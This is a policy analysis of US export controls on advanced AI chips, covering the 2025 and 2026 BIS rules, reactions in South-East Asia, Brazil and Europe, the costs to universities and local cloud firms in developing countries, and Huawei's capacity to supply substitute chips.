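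Despite export controls, Russia got many of the parts it wanted, but it paid much more for them. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the controlled goods China sold to Russia became 87 per cent more expensive between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sold elsewhere.

Pressure on third countries can work, especially on businesses with a lot to lose. AI chips should be easier to control than the parts that reach Russia through third countries, many of which are cheap and come from dozens of manufacturers. The politics are harder. Russia had invaded a neighbour, 141 states condemned it at the United Nations, and a coalition imposed the controls. The US wrote the chip rules alone, and it is asking South-East Asia to help it hold back China, the region's largest trading partner, which has done nothing comparable.

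### Europe's objection in January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule left 17 of the European Union's 27 members out of its most trusted group. The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected the day the rule came out. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk", and should be able to buy advanced chips without limits.

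The EU's objection to the Diffusion Rule was about law as well as pride. Goods move freely between EU countries and the Union conducts a single trade policy, so a German company can normally send a server to Poland as easily as to Bavaria. Under the rule, it could have needed American permission to send the server to Poland, though not to Bavaria. BIS might reply, correctly, that EU members differ in how well they enforce export controls, because each country does its own enforcement.

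### Five replies in November 2026

The five countries that BIS named in November 2026 had less bargaining power, and none refused to cooperate.

Singapore's ministries said that they do not condone companies using a connection with Singapore to break other countries' laws, including export controls. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that they were discussing "trusted access" for Singaporean companies with the US. The ministries' careful statement commits Singapore to act against those who break its own laws, but not to enforce American ones. A Straits Times headline later quoted Prime Minister Lawrence Wong calling American claims about the country's excess capacity "misguided and wrong".

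Thailand was the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that "we don't want to be a hub for transshipment" and that officials would examine data centres more closely. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports both her remark and Indonesia's reply that it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the effects. Earlier in 2026, during an inquiry that the FBI had requested, Indonesian officials had already raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found server racks without the chips that should have been in them.

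Malaysia told its data centres to comply with US rules on AI chips, but its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country had received no proof that tenants were breaching those rules by reexporting chips and "cannot simply accuse" them, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two weeks later, he told parliament that the authorities didn't know who was importing the chips and had asked the US for a list, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

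Malaysia's request is reasonable, but it is also an awkward admission, because the country has required export permits for these chips since July 2025 and its customs service should have its own import declarations. BIS now receives licence applications or monthly reports for most of the new chips going to Malaysia. US law makes licensing information confidential but lets the commerce secretary release it in the national interest, and helping Malaysia find smugglers would seem to qualify.

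Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that US companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. It would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing and making chips for their own markets. According to the Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he had also said this to President Trump in Manila. Anwar was talking about factories, whereas the November rule mainly concerns data centres and the chips they receive, so it isn't clear how much of that rule he was accepting. He said Malaysia was being flexible because it had "no other choice" if it wanted its electronics industry to advance.

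Brazil's government said it was assessing the impact (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026), but businesses objected more strongly. *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the Brazilian software association complained that the exemption for American companies puts Brazilian ones at a disadvantage, and urged the government and industry to raise this jointly with the US. *US AI chip rules for 5 countries* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) points out that Thai companies face the same disadvantage.

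*EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) notes that BIS named no Brazilian company and gave no specific evidence of diversion there. Without such evidence, Brazilians have looked for political explanations. Igor Lucena, an economist interviewed in *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump* (Galão, 2026), attributes the listing to American annoyance at Brazil's regulation of big technology companies and its criticism of Washington.

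He offers no proof, but the timing is suspicious. The same month, Brazil asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to investigate new US tariffs, and Trump demanded that the Philippines stop importing Brazilian food. *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump* (Galão, 2026) discusses these events together. It also reports that Trump wants to stop American companies from building data centres abroad and has threatened to tax those that continue. If he does, host countries will lose part of what they might have received for cooperating.

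### What happens to a country that "tolerates evasion"

In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and lists possible consequences. The US could restrict imports from such a country, require new licences for advanced chips going there, or lower its standing in the export control system, which could affect many goods besides chips. The US could also temporarily ban exports to foreign companies and individuals involved in the evasion, or put them on the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send American goods to anyone on that list, and BIS often refuses to grant one.

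Penalties for the companies involved are the easiest to defend, because they fall on people who took part. Import restrictions would fall on others, such as a furniture maker in Johor who has no influence over what a nearby data centre does with its chips.

BIS's summary of the rule doesn't define tolerating evasion. A government that takes bribes from smugglers plainly tolerates it. Malaysia is harder to classify, since it requires permits and is investigating Megaspeed's local unit, yet Chinese customs keep recording imports of expensive servers from Malaysia. Malaysia would probably pass a test based on effort but might fail one based on results, as might the US, where prosecutors say some of the diverted Super Micro servers were assembled.

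A country that thought the penalties unfair could complain to the WTO, but it would not get a quick remedy. WTO rules allow trade restrictions that a member considers necessary for its essential security, and the US maintains that each country judges this for itself. WTO panels have rejected that view, but the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing.

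Threats may still be useful. Thailand promised to scrutinise data centres more closely a day after the announcement. But fear of import restrictions mainly gives a government a reason to produce visible raids and statistics. A government that wants to stop smuggling for its own reasons will also share tip-offs that Washington doesn't have.

### Chips for China, licences for its neighbours

In a modern counterpart to Reagan's grain sales, BIS has been willing since January 2026 to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China itself. Trump had announced the change in December 2025 and said the US would take a 25 per cent share. The government arranged to collect that share as an import tariff when the chips pass through the US on their way to China.

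The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with the same TPP as the H100, qualifies, and the newer Blackwell chips do not. The Bureau of Industry and Security set these conditions besides the limit on volume:

- The product must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for them.
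- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States to confirm the chips' performance.
- The Chinese buyer must have physical security and check its customers, so that barred users can't gain remote access.
- The applicant must list remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or owned by companies there.

The volume limit is fairly loose. If Nvidia shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send 200,000 to China. That would equal about 30 per cent of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025.

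Sales started slowly. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that officials had approved small quantities for Chinese customers, but that it had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. In March, Jensen Huang said orders had arrived and production was restarting. Neither statement includes the number of chips delivered, so the size of the legal trade is unclear.

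The treatment of the neighbours looks odd beside this policy.

| Who would receive the H200s | How BIS treats the sale |
|---|---|
| A company in China, supplied from the US | Case by case, under the conditions above |
| The same company, supplied from Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| That company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| A Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers | Licence required, decided case by case |
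| An American company's data centre in Malaysia | No licence under the five-country requirement if the supplier files reports |

BIS can defend much of this. It wants to keep China's computing power below America's, and it can do that only if it knows how many chips China gets. A licensed sale involves a known buyer, a counted shipment and a tested chip, while smugglers ignore any limit BIS sets. Most of the suspected diversion now involves Blackwell chips, which BIS does not offer to China on these terms, and it is consistent to sell China weaker chips while restricting stronger ones. Supporters of the sales also argue that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

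That defence explains why BIS refuses H200s shipped from Malaysia to China, since they would bypass the laboratory, the limit and the tariff. But it doesn't explain the third row. If a company can be trusted with H200s in Shanghai, where American inspectors can't easily go, it is hard to see why its subsidiary in Johor should face a presumption of denial under the same conditions. BIS could treat the two places consistently by applying the January conditions in both or by refusing exports to both.

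Washington also damages its own case for the controls by approving some advanced chips for sale to China and taking a share of the price. It tells South-East Asian governments that such chips in Chinese hands are a danger serious enough to justify inspections, lost investment and threats of import restrictions. A Malaysian minister who has to defend the controls in parliament could reasonably question how serious that danger is.

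### Controls agreed among suppliers

Other countries could also control this trade. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Japanese firms supply other essential equipment and materials. TSMC's factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that goes into them. If these governments adopted the same licensing policy as the US, much of the dispute about jurisdiction would disappear, because each would be regulating exports from its own territory.

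The controls on chipmaking equipment show that agreement with other countries is possible but slow. The US imposed its controls in October 2022 and reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan the following January. Japan's restrictions on 23 types of equipment took effect in July 2023, and Dutch restrictions on additional machines took effect that September. Chinese chipmakers used the time to stock up, and in the third quarter of 2023 they accounted for 46 per cent of machine sales at the Dutch manufacturer ASML.

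The US has rewarded partners that adopt comparable export controls. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened the US foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, among others, because they had comparable controls, but did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan. Taiwan has since moved closer to the American position, requiring licences in 2025 for exports to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC.

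The Wassenaar Arrangement, the international forum that replaced CoCom in 1996, is little help because it works by consensus and includes Russia. A smaller group of suppliers could agree much faster, but each would want a say in the terms. If Taiwan and South Korea had helped to enforce a ban on H200s for China, they would presumably have expected Washington to consult them before relaxing it. The US would therefore have to give up some of its freedom to change its mind, as it did over the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and the H200 in January 2026.

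Even if supplier countries agreed on the rules, Malaysia and Brazil would still be subject to them without having helped write them or consented to them. The arrangements with neutral countries in the 1980s suggest how to include them. Supplier countries could publish the controls they expect, such as an inventory of large data centres and prompt checks on suspicious exports, and promise licence-free access to any country that adopts them. Singapore would be an obvious first applicant because it has a strong customs service and an interest in "trusted access".

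## What do the rules cost developing countries?

Companies, universities and hospitals abroad lose out because of the controls whether or not their governments accept the rules. How much they lose depends partly on how many advanced chips their country has or could realistically get, and most developing countries have very few.

### Who has AI computing power?

In 2025 researchers at Oxford University found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries, about one in six. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of AI chips in public clouds. The census divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough powerful chips to develop AI models, a "Compute South" whose chips are mostly suited to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with almost none.

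North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region account for more than 90 per cent of leading companies' projected AI capacity, according to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026). Africa, Latin America and the Middle East share the rest, and the Gulf's plans probably make up much of that remainder.

*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts 64 data centres in South Africa, 28 in Nigeria, 19 in Kenya, 14 in Morocco and 13 in Egypt. These counts are a poor guide to AI capacity, because most data centres hold ordinary servers for websites and company records. Cassava, a pan-African technology company, announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and about 12,000 more in four other African countries. This was one of the continent's biggest AI projects, and its planned total of about 15,000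 chips is about a ninth of the number that Megaspeed alone imported.

Latin America attracts about 1 per cent of the world's investment in AI, although it produces over 6 per cent of the world's output, according to a 2025 index from the UN's economic commission for the region and a Chilean research centre. India's government has gathered about 38,000 AI chips that researchers and start-ups can rent at a subsidised price. Malaysia has the largest concentration of AI chips in South-East Asia, and much of it serves foreign users.

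A country that hosts a data centre may not control it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examines 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate nearly half of them, measured by investment.

### Refusals, delays and lawyers

The November 2026 rule is too new for anyone to know how often BIS will refuse a licence under it. In fiscal year 2023 BIS approved 85 per cent of the nearly 38,000 applications it processed for goods of all kinds, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

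Some of the world's poorest countries are less likely to get licenses. Haiti, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are in Country Group D:5 because of arms embargoes unrelated to China, and BIS presumes denial for advanced chips going there. In January 2026 it relaxed this policy for the H200, but only for China and Macau, so the formal test for exporting that chip to Haiti is now stricter than the test for exporting it to China.

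Elsewhere, delay is the more likely problem. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat and a critic of the administration, cited BIS's own reports that the average licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than its 2019 to 2023 average. Warren also said that the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff. The five-country requirement now adds to BIS's workload.

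The 62-day average covers every kind of product, and chips seem to take longer. According to industry figures in Transport Topics, chip licences for allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025. For *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 American technology exporters in early 2026. More than half reported average reviews of over 180 days, and a third reported 300 to 390 days, although the law generally gives BIS 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president.

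CSIS found its respondents through industry associations that want faster licensing, and exporters with bad experiences were more likely to answer. Most respondents also sell to China, where licences take longest. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), some applications had been pending for one to two years. The most relevant figure for Malaysia or Brazil is probably the median of 135 days among exporters that did not count China as a primary market, but it comes from only seven companies.

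A long wait matters more for AI chips than for most machines because better chips appear every year or so. If a chip is worth buying for about five years after its release, a 62-day wait uses up 3 per cent of that time and a 300-day wait uses up 16 per cent.

Uncertainty about the length of the wait adds to its cost. A company that knew it would wait 135 days could order earlier. If the wait might be anything from 60 to 300 days, the company has to either pay for an empty building and unused electricity or risk having its chips arrive before there is anywhere to put them. More than half of the exporters CSIS surveyed said delays had lost them business. A fifth were restructuring their operations to avoid some controlled products, which leaves foreign buyers with fewer suppliers.

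Some applicants also pay for advice. Two-fifths of CSIS's respondents had hired consultants or lawyers to help them get licences, and several had chosen law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out what was happening to their applications. The respondents were mostly large companies with full-time compliance staff. Such costs are a larger share of a small buyer's spending. If the paperwork for an order cost $50,000 and an H100 cost $25,000, the paperwork would add 3 per cent to the price of 64 chips, but only about 0.003 per cent to the price of 60,000.

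There is less evidence on prices. Some exporters told CSIS that delays left them with storage costs and late penalties, which they will presumably try to pass on to buyers. But in Malaysia, the rule could make computing power cheaper for a while, because data-centre companies that lose Chinese customers will need to replace them. A Malaysian start-up can rent the chips in those data centres without an American licence, but if it wants to buy them, somebody has to apply for one, even though the chips are already in the country.

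### Johor and its Chinese customers

The state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, is Malaysia's main data-centre hub. According to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026), data centres accounted for 0.4 per cent of Malaysia's approved investment in 2021 (RM1.25 billion) and 43.9 per cent in the first half of 2026 (RM95.8 billion). AsiaOne puts the data-centre total since 2021 at nearly $100 billion.

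Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose who uses them, but people in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. That half could run roughly 470,000 H100s, at about 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling. The true number must be much lower, because many of the servers run social media and online shops on ordinary processors. Still, the figure shows why Washington was interested in Johor.

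Teoh reports that Nvidia also requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of their business. A partner at that limit could lose nearly half its income if BIS refused it a licence.

By 13 November 2026, two days before BIS announced the rule, bankers were telling Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled and might stay stalled for up to six months. Investors were worried about the investigations into Megaspeed as well as the expected controls. YTL Power, whose parent company is one of Nvidia's Malaysian partners, lost RM5.5 billion that week, about an eighth of its market value. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL site in Johor.

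On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on a trade blacklist. Malaysia responded by telling data centres not to host them, lease space to them or provide them with services.

For *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Mustaffa (2026) interviewed people in the industry about what might follow. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, said that investors had not left Johor but had become "more selective", and that projects dependent on Chinese customers might not get funding. A source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the contracted future capacity in South-East Asia might never be built. Other sources said that data centres with established customers and a wider range of services are at less risk.

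Some of that future capacity was doubtful anyway. The Shanghai source said operators had reserved far more electricity than they needed, half of it for Chinese customers, to lock in the price. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country's 117 data centres could draw up to 23,500 megawatts. That is nearly 17 times the present capacity and roughly what all of peninsular Malaysia uses at its peak. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) describes the 117 as approved projects, and many of them would probably never have been built.

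Approvals were also slowing before November. Mustaffa puts the total for data centres and cloud computing at RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting Teoh's figure for the first half leaves RM27.7 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of RM47.9 billion in each of the first two. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and the two totals may not cover exactly the same projects. But The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also says the industry already faced questions about its financing and returns, which is consistent with a slowdown.

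Malaysians also stand to lose only a fraction of the investment totals, because much of the cost of an AI data centre is imported hardware, and that money leaves the country at once. Malaysia keeps what the owners spend on land, construction, electricity and wages, but a finished data centre employs few people for its size. The losses are still serious for the builders, landlords and lenders involved.

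### Brazil's plans and the port of Pecém

Brazil has fewer AI data centres than Malaysia and is trying to build its own computing power. Its national AI plan, launched in 2024, set aside about R$23 billion over four years and included a public supercomputer. The National Laboratory for Scientific Computing is now leading a supercomputing project worth about R$1 billion that may need thousands of advanced chips, Queiroz reports. BIS has not blocked the project, but if the laboratory chooses American chips, it will probably need an American licence as well as money and a supplier.

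Brazil also has Redata, a programme of tax incentives for data centres. Under the version first issued in September 2025, the government waived federal taxes on equipment and asked data centres to reserve a tenth of their capacity for the Brazilian market. The incentives reduce the tax on Nvidia servers but don't affect how long BIS takes to approve the shipments.

The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason for Brazil's unexplained listing is an enormous data centre planned by TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance created. The centre is under construction in the north-eastern port of Pecém.

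If BIS listed Brazil because of Pecém, listing the whole country is a clumsy response. The controls on Chinese-owned buyers and on large-scale renting already apply to such a site, although TikTok might avoid the renting controls because BIS exempts commercial recommender systems. BIS could have narrowed that exemption or required a licence for large sites whose main customer is Chinese. Instead, it requires a licence for almost every Brazilian buyer, including public institutions.

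### Sixty-four chips for a university

Suppose a public university in Brazil wants 64 H100s, enough to fill eight servers. A laboratory could use them to adapt an existing language model to Brazilian medical records, or to train small models of its own. Their combined TPP is

64 × 15,832 = 1,013,248

That is less than 4 per cent of the yearly allowance under the January 2025 rule's small-order exemption, so the university would only have had to sign a certificate and buy directly from a supplier.

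That exemption seems to be gone. Morrison Foerster says that BIS removed several of the Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions, and it doesn't say that this one survived. The H100 is also too powerful to qualify for the exception that BIS created in 2023 for weaker data-centre chips.

| | January 2025 rule, as written | In practice, May 2025 to November 2026 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for 64 H100s? | No | No | Yes |
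| Main paperwork | A certificate from the university | The seller's ordinary checks | A licence application |
| Likely wait for BIS | None | None | Perhaps two to six months |
| Licence to rent 64 H100s instead? | No | No | No |

The wait in the last column is a rough guess based on the BIS average and the CSIS survey, since BIS has not published processing times for the new requirement. A university with a grant that expires at the end of the year could lose the money before the licence arrives.

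Renting avoids the licence, but how well it replaces buying depends on how much the university uses the chips. Renting 64 of them all year would cost about $1.4 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour. Buying them would cost about $1.6 million at $25,000 each, plus perhaps $100,000 a year for electricity, as well as the cost of staff and a suitable room. If the university keeps the chips busy for four years, renting costs more than twice as much as the chips and electricity. If it uses them for only a few weeks a year, renting is much cheaper.

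The rule can also be stricter on a university than on a company that rents chips to Chinese customers. A data-centre company in Argentina can buy 757 H100s without a licence and rent them all to a company in Shenzhen, because the order stays below the data-centre threshold, while the Brazilian university needs a licence for 64 for its own use. BIS could reply that an operator can cut off a customer who rents, whereas a chip sold in Brazil might be smuggled elsewhere. But a university with a fixed address and a public budget is unlikely to smuggle chips, and an inspector could count its eight servers in minutes.

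### Local cloud companies and their American rivals

Because American-owned companies are exempt from the five-country requirement if their suppliers file monthly reports, they have a head start over local competitors.

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company and an American one both offer a bank in Kuala Lumpur the use of 1,000 H100s. The American company can install its chips as soon as they arrive. If the Malaysian company has to wait 135 days for a licence, it loses about $8 million in rent at $2.50 per chip-hour, or about a third of what the chips cost. More likely, it would lose the contract, since few banks would wait four months for chips they could use now.

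The difference also affects borrowing. A banker told Teoh that "if the GPUs can't come in, you can't even offer any compute". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) A lender will worry about that much more with a Malaysian company than with an American one, even if both have the same customers.

The exemption benefits some local businesses, because American cloud companies buy electricity from local suppliers and often lease buildings from local landlords. The United States is also Malaysia's largest foreign investor, according to Mustaffa, so the exemption protects an important source of money. Customers who only want to rent computing power may hardly notice who owns it.

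The rules hurt the businesses that want to own the chips. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Siam.AI in Thailand and Converge ICT in the Philippines among the private companies investing in AI infrastructure. Siam.AI now needs a licence for new advanced chips and Converge doesn't, because BIS listed Thailand but not the Philippines. Japanese and European cloud companies also need licences in the five countries, so the exemption favours American companies over those of close allies.

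A country that rents computing power from American companies is also more exposed to decisions made elsewhere. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European Union sanctions that India had not joined. It restored them after Nayara went to court. Anthropic's customers everywhere lost access to two models for more than two weeks in June 2026 because of an American order. A local company that owns its chips can keep using them during such a dispute, but it will still need American approval to replace them.

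### Would poor countries have got the chips anyway?

Defenders of the controls have good replies to many of these complaints.

Few poor countries would have reached the caps in the 2025 rule, especially as small orders didn't count towards them. Cassava's 3,000 chips for South Africa would have used 6 per cent of the country's allowance if they had all been H100s bought under ordinary licences. Malaysia, India and Brazil had larger ambitions, but their companies could apply for validated status, which had much higher limits.

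The caps would have become tighter over time. BIS measured them in total processing performance (TPP), so a cap of 50,000 H100s allowed at most 25,000 Blackwell chips. A country that started late would have had to fit more demand under the same cap. Still, the cap covered only three years, and BIS could have raised it.

The November 2026 rule newly affects only five countries. One of them, Singapore, is rich, and none of the other four is among the world's poorest. Buyers in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa, India and the Philippines need no licence unless they have a Chinese parent company or the chips are for a barred use. The 2023 rules already required licences for buyers in other developing countries, including Egypt and Pakistan, which together have more than 350 million people. However, BIS presumes approval for most buyers in the developing countries covered by those rules.

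Almost everyone outside D:5 and Macau can also still rent chips. A Kenyan start-up, for example, can rent as many as it can afford. But *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* notes that most African customers have to use data centres on other continents, which means slower connections, charges for moving data and legal difficulties with sending personal records abroad. They also have to pay in foreign currency, which can be scarce.

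The strongest reply is that other shortages often limit developing countries before the rules do. The same work describes blackouts as a daily reality in much of West and Central Africa and says that reliable electricity often determines where the big technology companies build. Borrowing can also be expensive. Brazil's central bank kept its main interest rate at 15 per cent for the whole second half of 2025. At that rate, a $1.6 million loan to buy chips would cost $240,000 a year in interest, probably far more than the paperwork for a licence. Skilled engineers are scarce too, and many of them emigrate. In places with these problems, removing every American control would bring in few extra chips.

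This argument is convincing for the poorest countries but much weaker for middle-income ones. The controls hurt a country most when it already has the other things it needs to use the chips. Johor had found electricity, investors and customers but still needed chips. Brazil has plenty of renewable power and a budget for its supercomputer.

### Should bystanders pay for a rivalry?

The complaint about fairness is that a Brazilian university has to wait because somebody else in Brazil might break the rules. The university has no part in the contest between the United States and China and hasn't smuggled anything, and its government had no say in the rules.

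A seller's freedom to refuse a sale doesn't make every condition it sets fair. A town's only pharmacist might be free to close the shop, but few people would think it fair to make customers from one neighbourhood wait two months because someone from there had once resold medicine. The US is in a similar position because Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips.

Governments have burdened bystanders for security reasons before. In the First World War, neutral countries such as the Netherlands and Denmark could pass goods on to Germany, so Britain tried to limit their imports to roughly what they had consumed before the war. A Dutch company, the Netherlands Overseas Trust, guaranteed that imports would stay in the country. The caps and certificates of 2025 closely resemble these measures. But Britain was fighting Germany, which justified hardships that a peacetime rivalry may not. Basing limits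 on past use also allowed the neutrals a normal level of trade, but it would stop a country with no AI chips from getting any.

The costs also depend on the baseline. American controls partly caused Johor's boom, since Chinese companies came there to rent chips that they couldn't import. Without any controls, much of that computing power would have gone to China. Malaysia can't easily claim that Washington harmed it by ending business that American policy had created. It has a better complaint about how Washington changed the rules, since people had borrowed and built while renting was outside them.

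Some bystanders may also gain from the controls. If the controls slow the development of Chinese weapons, the Philippines, which has a bitter dispute with China over the South China Sea, gets some protection, while Brazil gets very little. The United States also benefits when a safer system for selling chips lets its companies sell more.

In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that bystanders' interests mattered. It wrote that AI could improve health care, education and access to food, and that the world could get the full benefit only if trustworthy foreign organisations obtained large quantities of chips or advanced models. It also pledged support for the UN's development goals, which the Trump administration rejected two months later.

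A reasonable standard would allow the rules to burden bystanders if the burden is necessary to prevent diversion, fairly small, and no larger than it has to be. Inspecting a 50,000-chip data centre easily meets that standard, but making a university wait for 64 chips probably doesn't. The advantage for American cloud companies is the hardest to defend, because an exemption for companies with good security, regardless of nationality, could achieve the same purpose.

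### Ways to reduce the cost

BIS could bring back an exemption for small orders and limit it to buyers that are easy to check, such as universities, public hospitals and research institutes on a list that the host government confirms. This would be harder to abuse than the 2025 version because a public university can't be set up quickly. If 100 Brazilian institutions bought 64 H100s each, they would have 6,400. Even if all of those chips ended up in China, they would add only about 1 per cent to Epoch AI's estimate of what smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025.

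For somewhat larger orders, BIS could copy its 2023 exception and require only notice and a wait of up to 25 days. CSIS recommends more licensing officers, automatic updates for applicants, and letting career staff decide routine cases without senior officials. Publishing processing times by country would also help companies and banks plan for delays. BIS could still refuse buyers it distrusts under all of these changes.

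The exemption for American companies could be extended to any company that accepts equivalent obligations. A Malaysian cloud company could file the same monthly reports, allow surprise audits and agree to answer to an American court if chips disappear. This would do little harm to security, and it would give BIS access to the records of companies that are otherwise hard to reach under American law.

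Shared public computing could reduce both the burden of the rules and the risk that chips are passed on. If 30 Latin American universities each bought 64 chips, officials would have 30 licences to process and 30 sites to monitor. If the universities shared a regional centre with 1,920 chips, officials would have one licence and one site, and each university could use more than 64 chips when others were not using their share. India's subsidised programme shows that a government can organise something similar on a larger scale, although it mainly buys computing time from private companies. A regional centre would still need reliable electricity, skilled staff and members willing to pay for a facility in another country.

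BIS could make most of these changes without a new law, and it is still accepting comments on the November rule. The universities and small companies with the most to gain are unlikely to have a lawyer in Washington to request the changes.

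## Do wide controls drive buyers to Chinese suppliers?

A buyer who waits months for an American licence, or never gets one, might order Chinese chips instead. This is Nvidia and other American companies' main strategic objection to the controls. In May 2025 Jensen Huang called the controls a "failure" that had cost American companies billions of dollars in sales (Fortune, 2025). Chip executives also argue that the controls encourage China to develop its own advanced chips.

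Those complaints are largely about sales to China itself. For the objection to count against controls on third countries, four things have to be true:

1. The US refuses buyers in those countries, or delays them so long that they look elsewhere.
2. Chinese companies have enough chips to sell them.
3. The chips are good enough for what the buyers want to do.
4. Software then keeps the buyers with their Chinese supplier, even if American chips become available again.

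Without the last step, American companies lose some sales but not lasting influence.

The first step is only partly true today. Outside the D:5 countries, most buyers face a delay rather than a refusal, and nearly all of them can rent from an American cloud company in the meantime. The step is most plausible for a local company that wants to own its chips or a government that wants a national computer under its own control.

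### How many chips can Huawei make?

Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) calls it the most credible foreign challenger to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. They are weaker than Nvidia's, so they amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips amount to about 23 million:

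880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 per cent

Huawei's share is at most 6 per cent, even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the controls, also estimated 4 per cent for 2026, even with a generous assumption of two million Ascend chips.

Memory is the tightest limit. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's own production is only starting to grow.

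| Ascend chips in 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM (a highly speculative figure) |

The processors are a problem too. Because of the controls on chipmaking equipment, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030.

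Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make. Huawei's 910C had sold out in China by August 2026 (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, citing tight component supplies. It also reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

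This demand comes from what Bruegel describes as a captive market in China, which US controls and Beijing's subsidies and purchasing rules both helped create. That market is the best evidence for Huang's view, because Huawei can invest the income from it in better chips. But it is evidence about the controls on China, not those on its neighbours. If anything, the November 2026 rule reduces what Huawei can export for now, because Chinese companies that lose their rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia will want more Ascends at home.

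### Good enough for what?

The 950DT does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as the four-year-old H100. Tom's Hardware rates the other version, the 950PR, between the H100 and the H200. That comparison probably relies on 4-bit numbers, which the two older Nvidia chips cannot process natively, so it makes Huawei's chip look better than it is.

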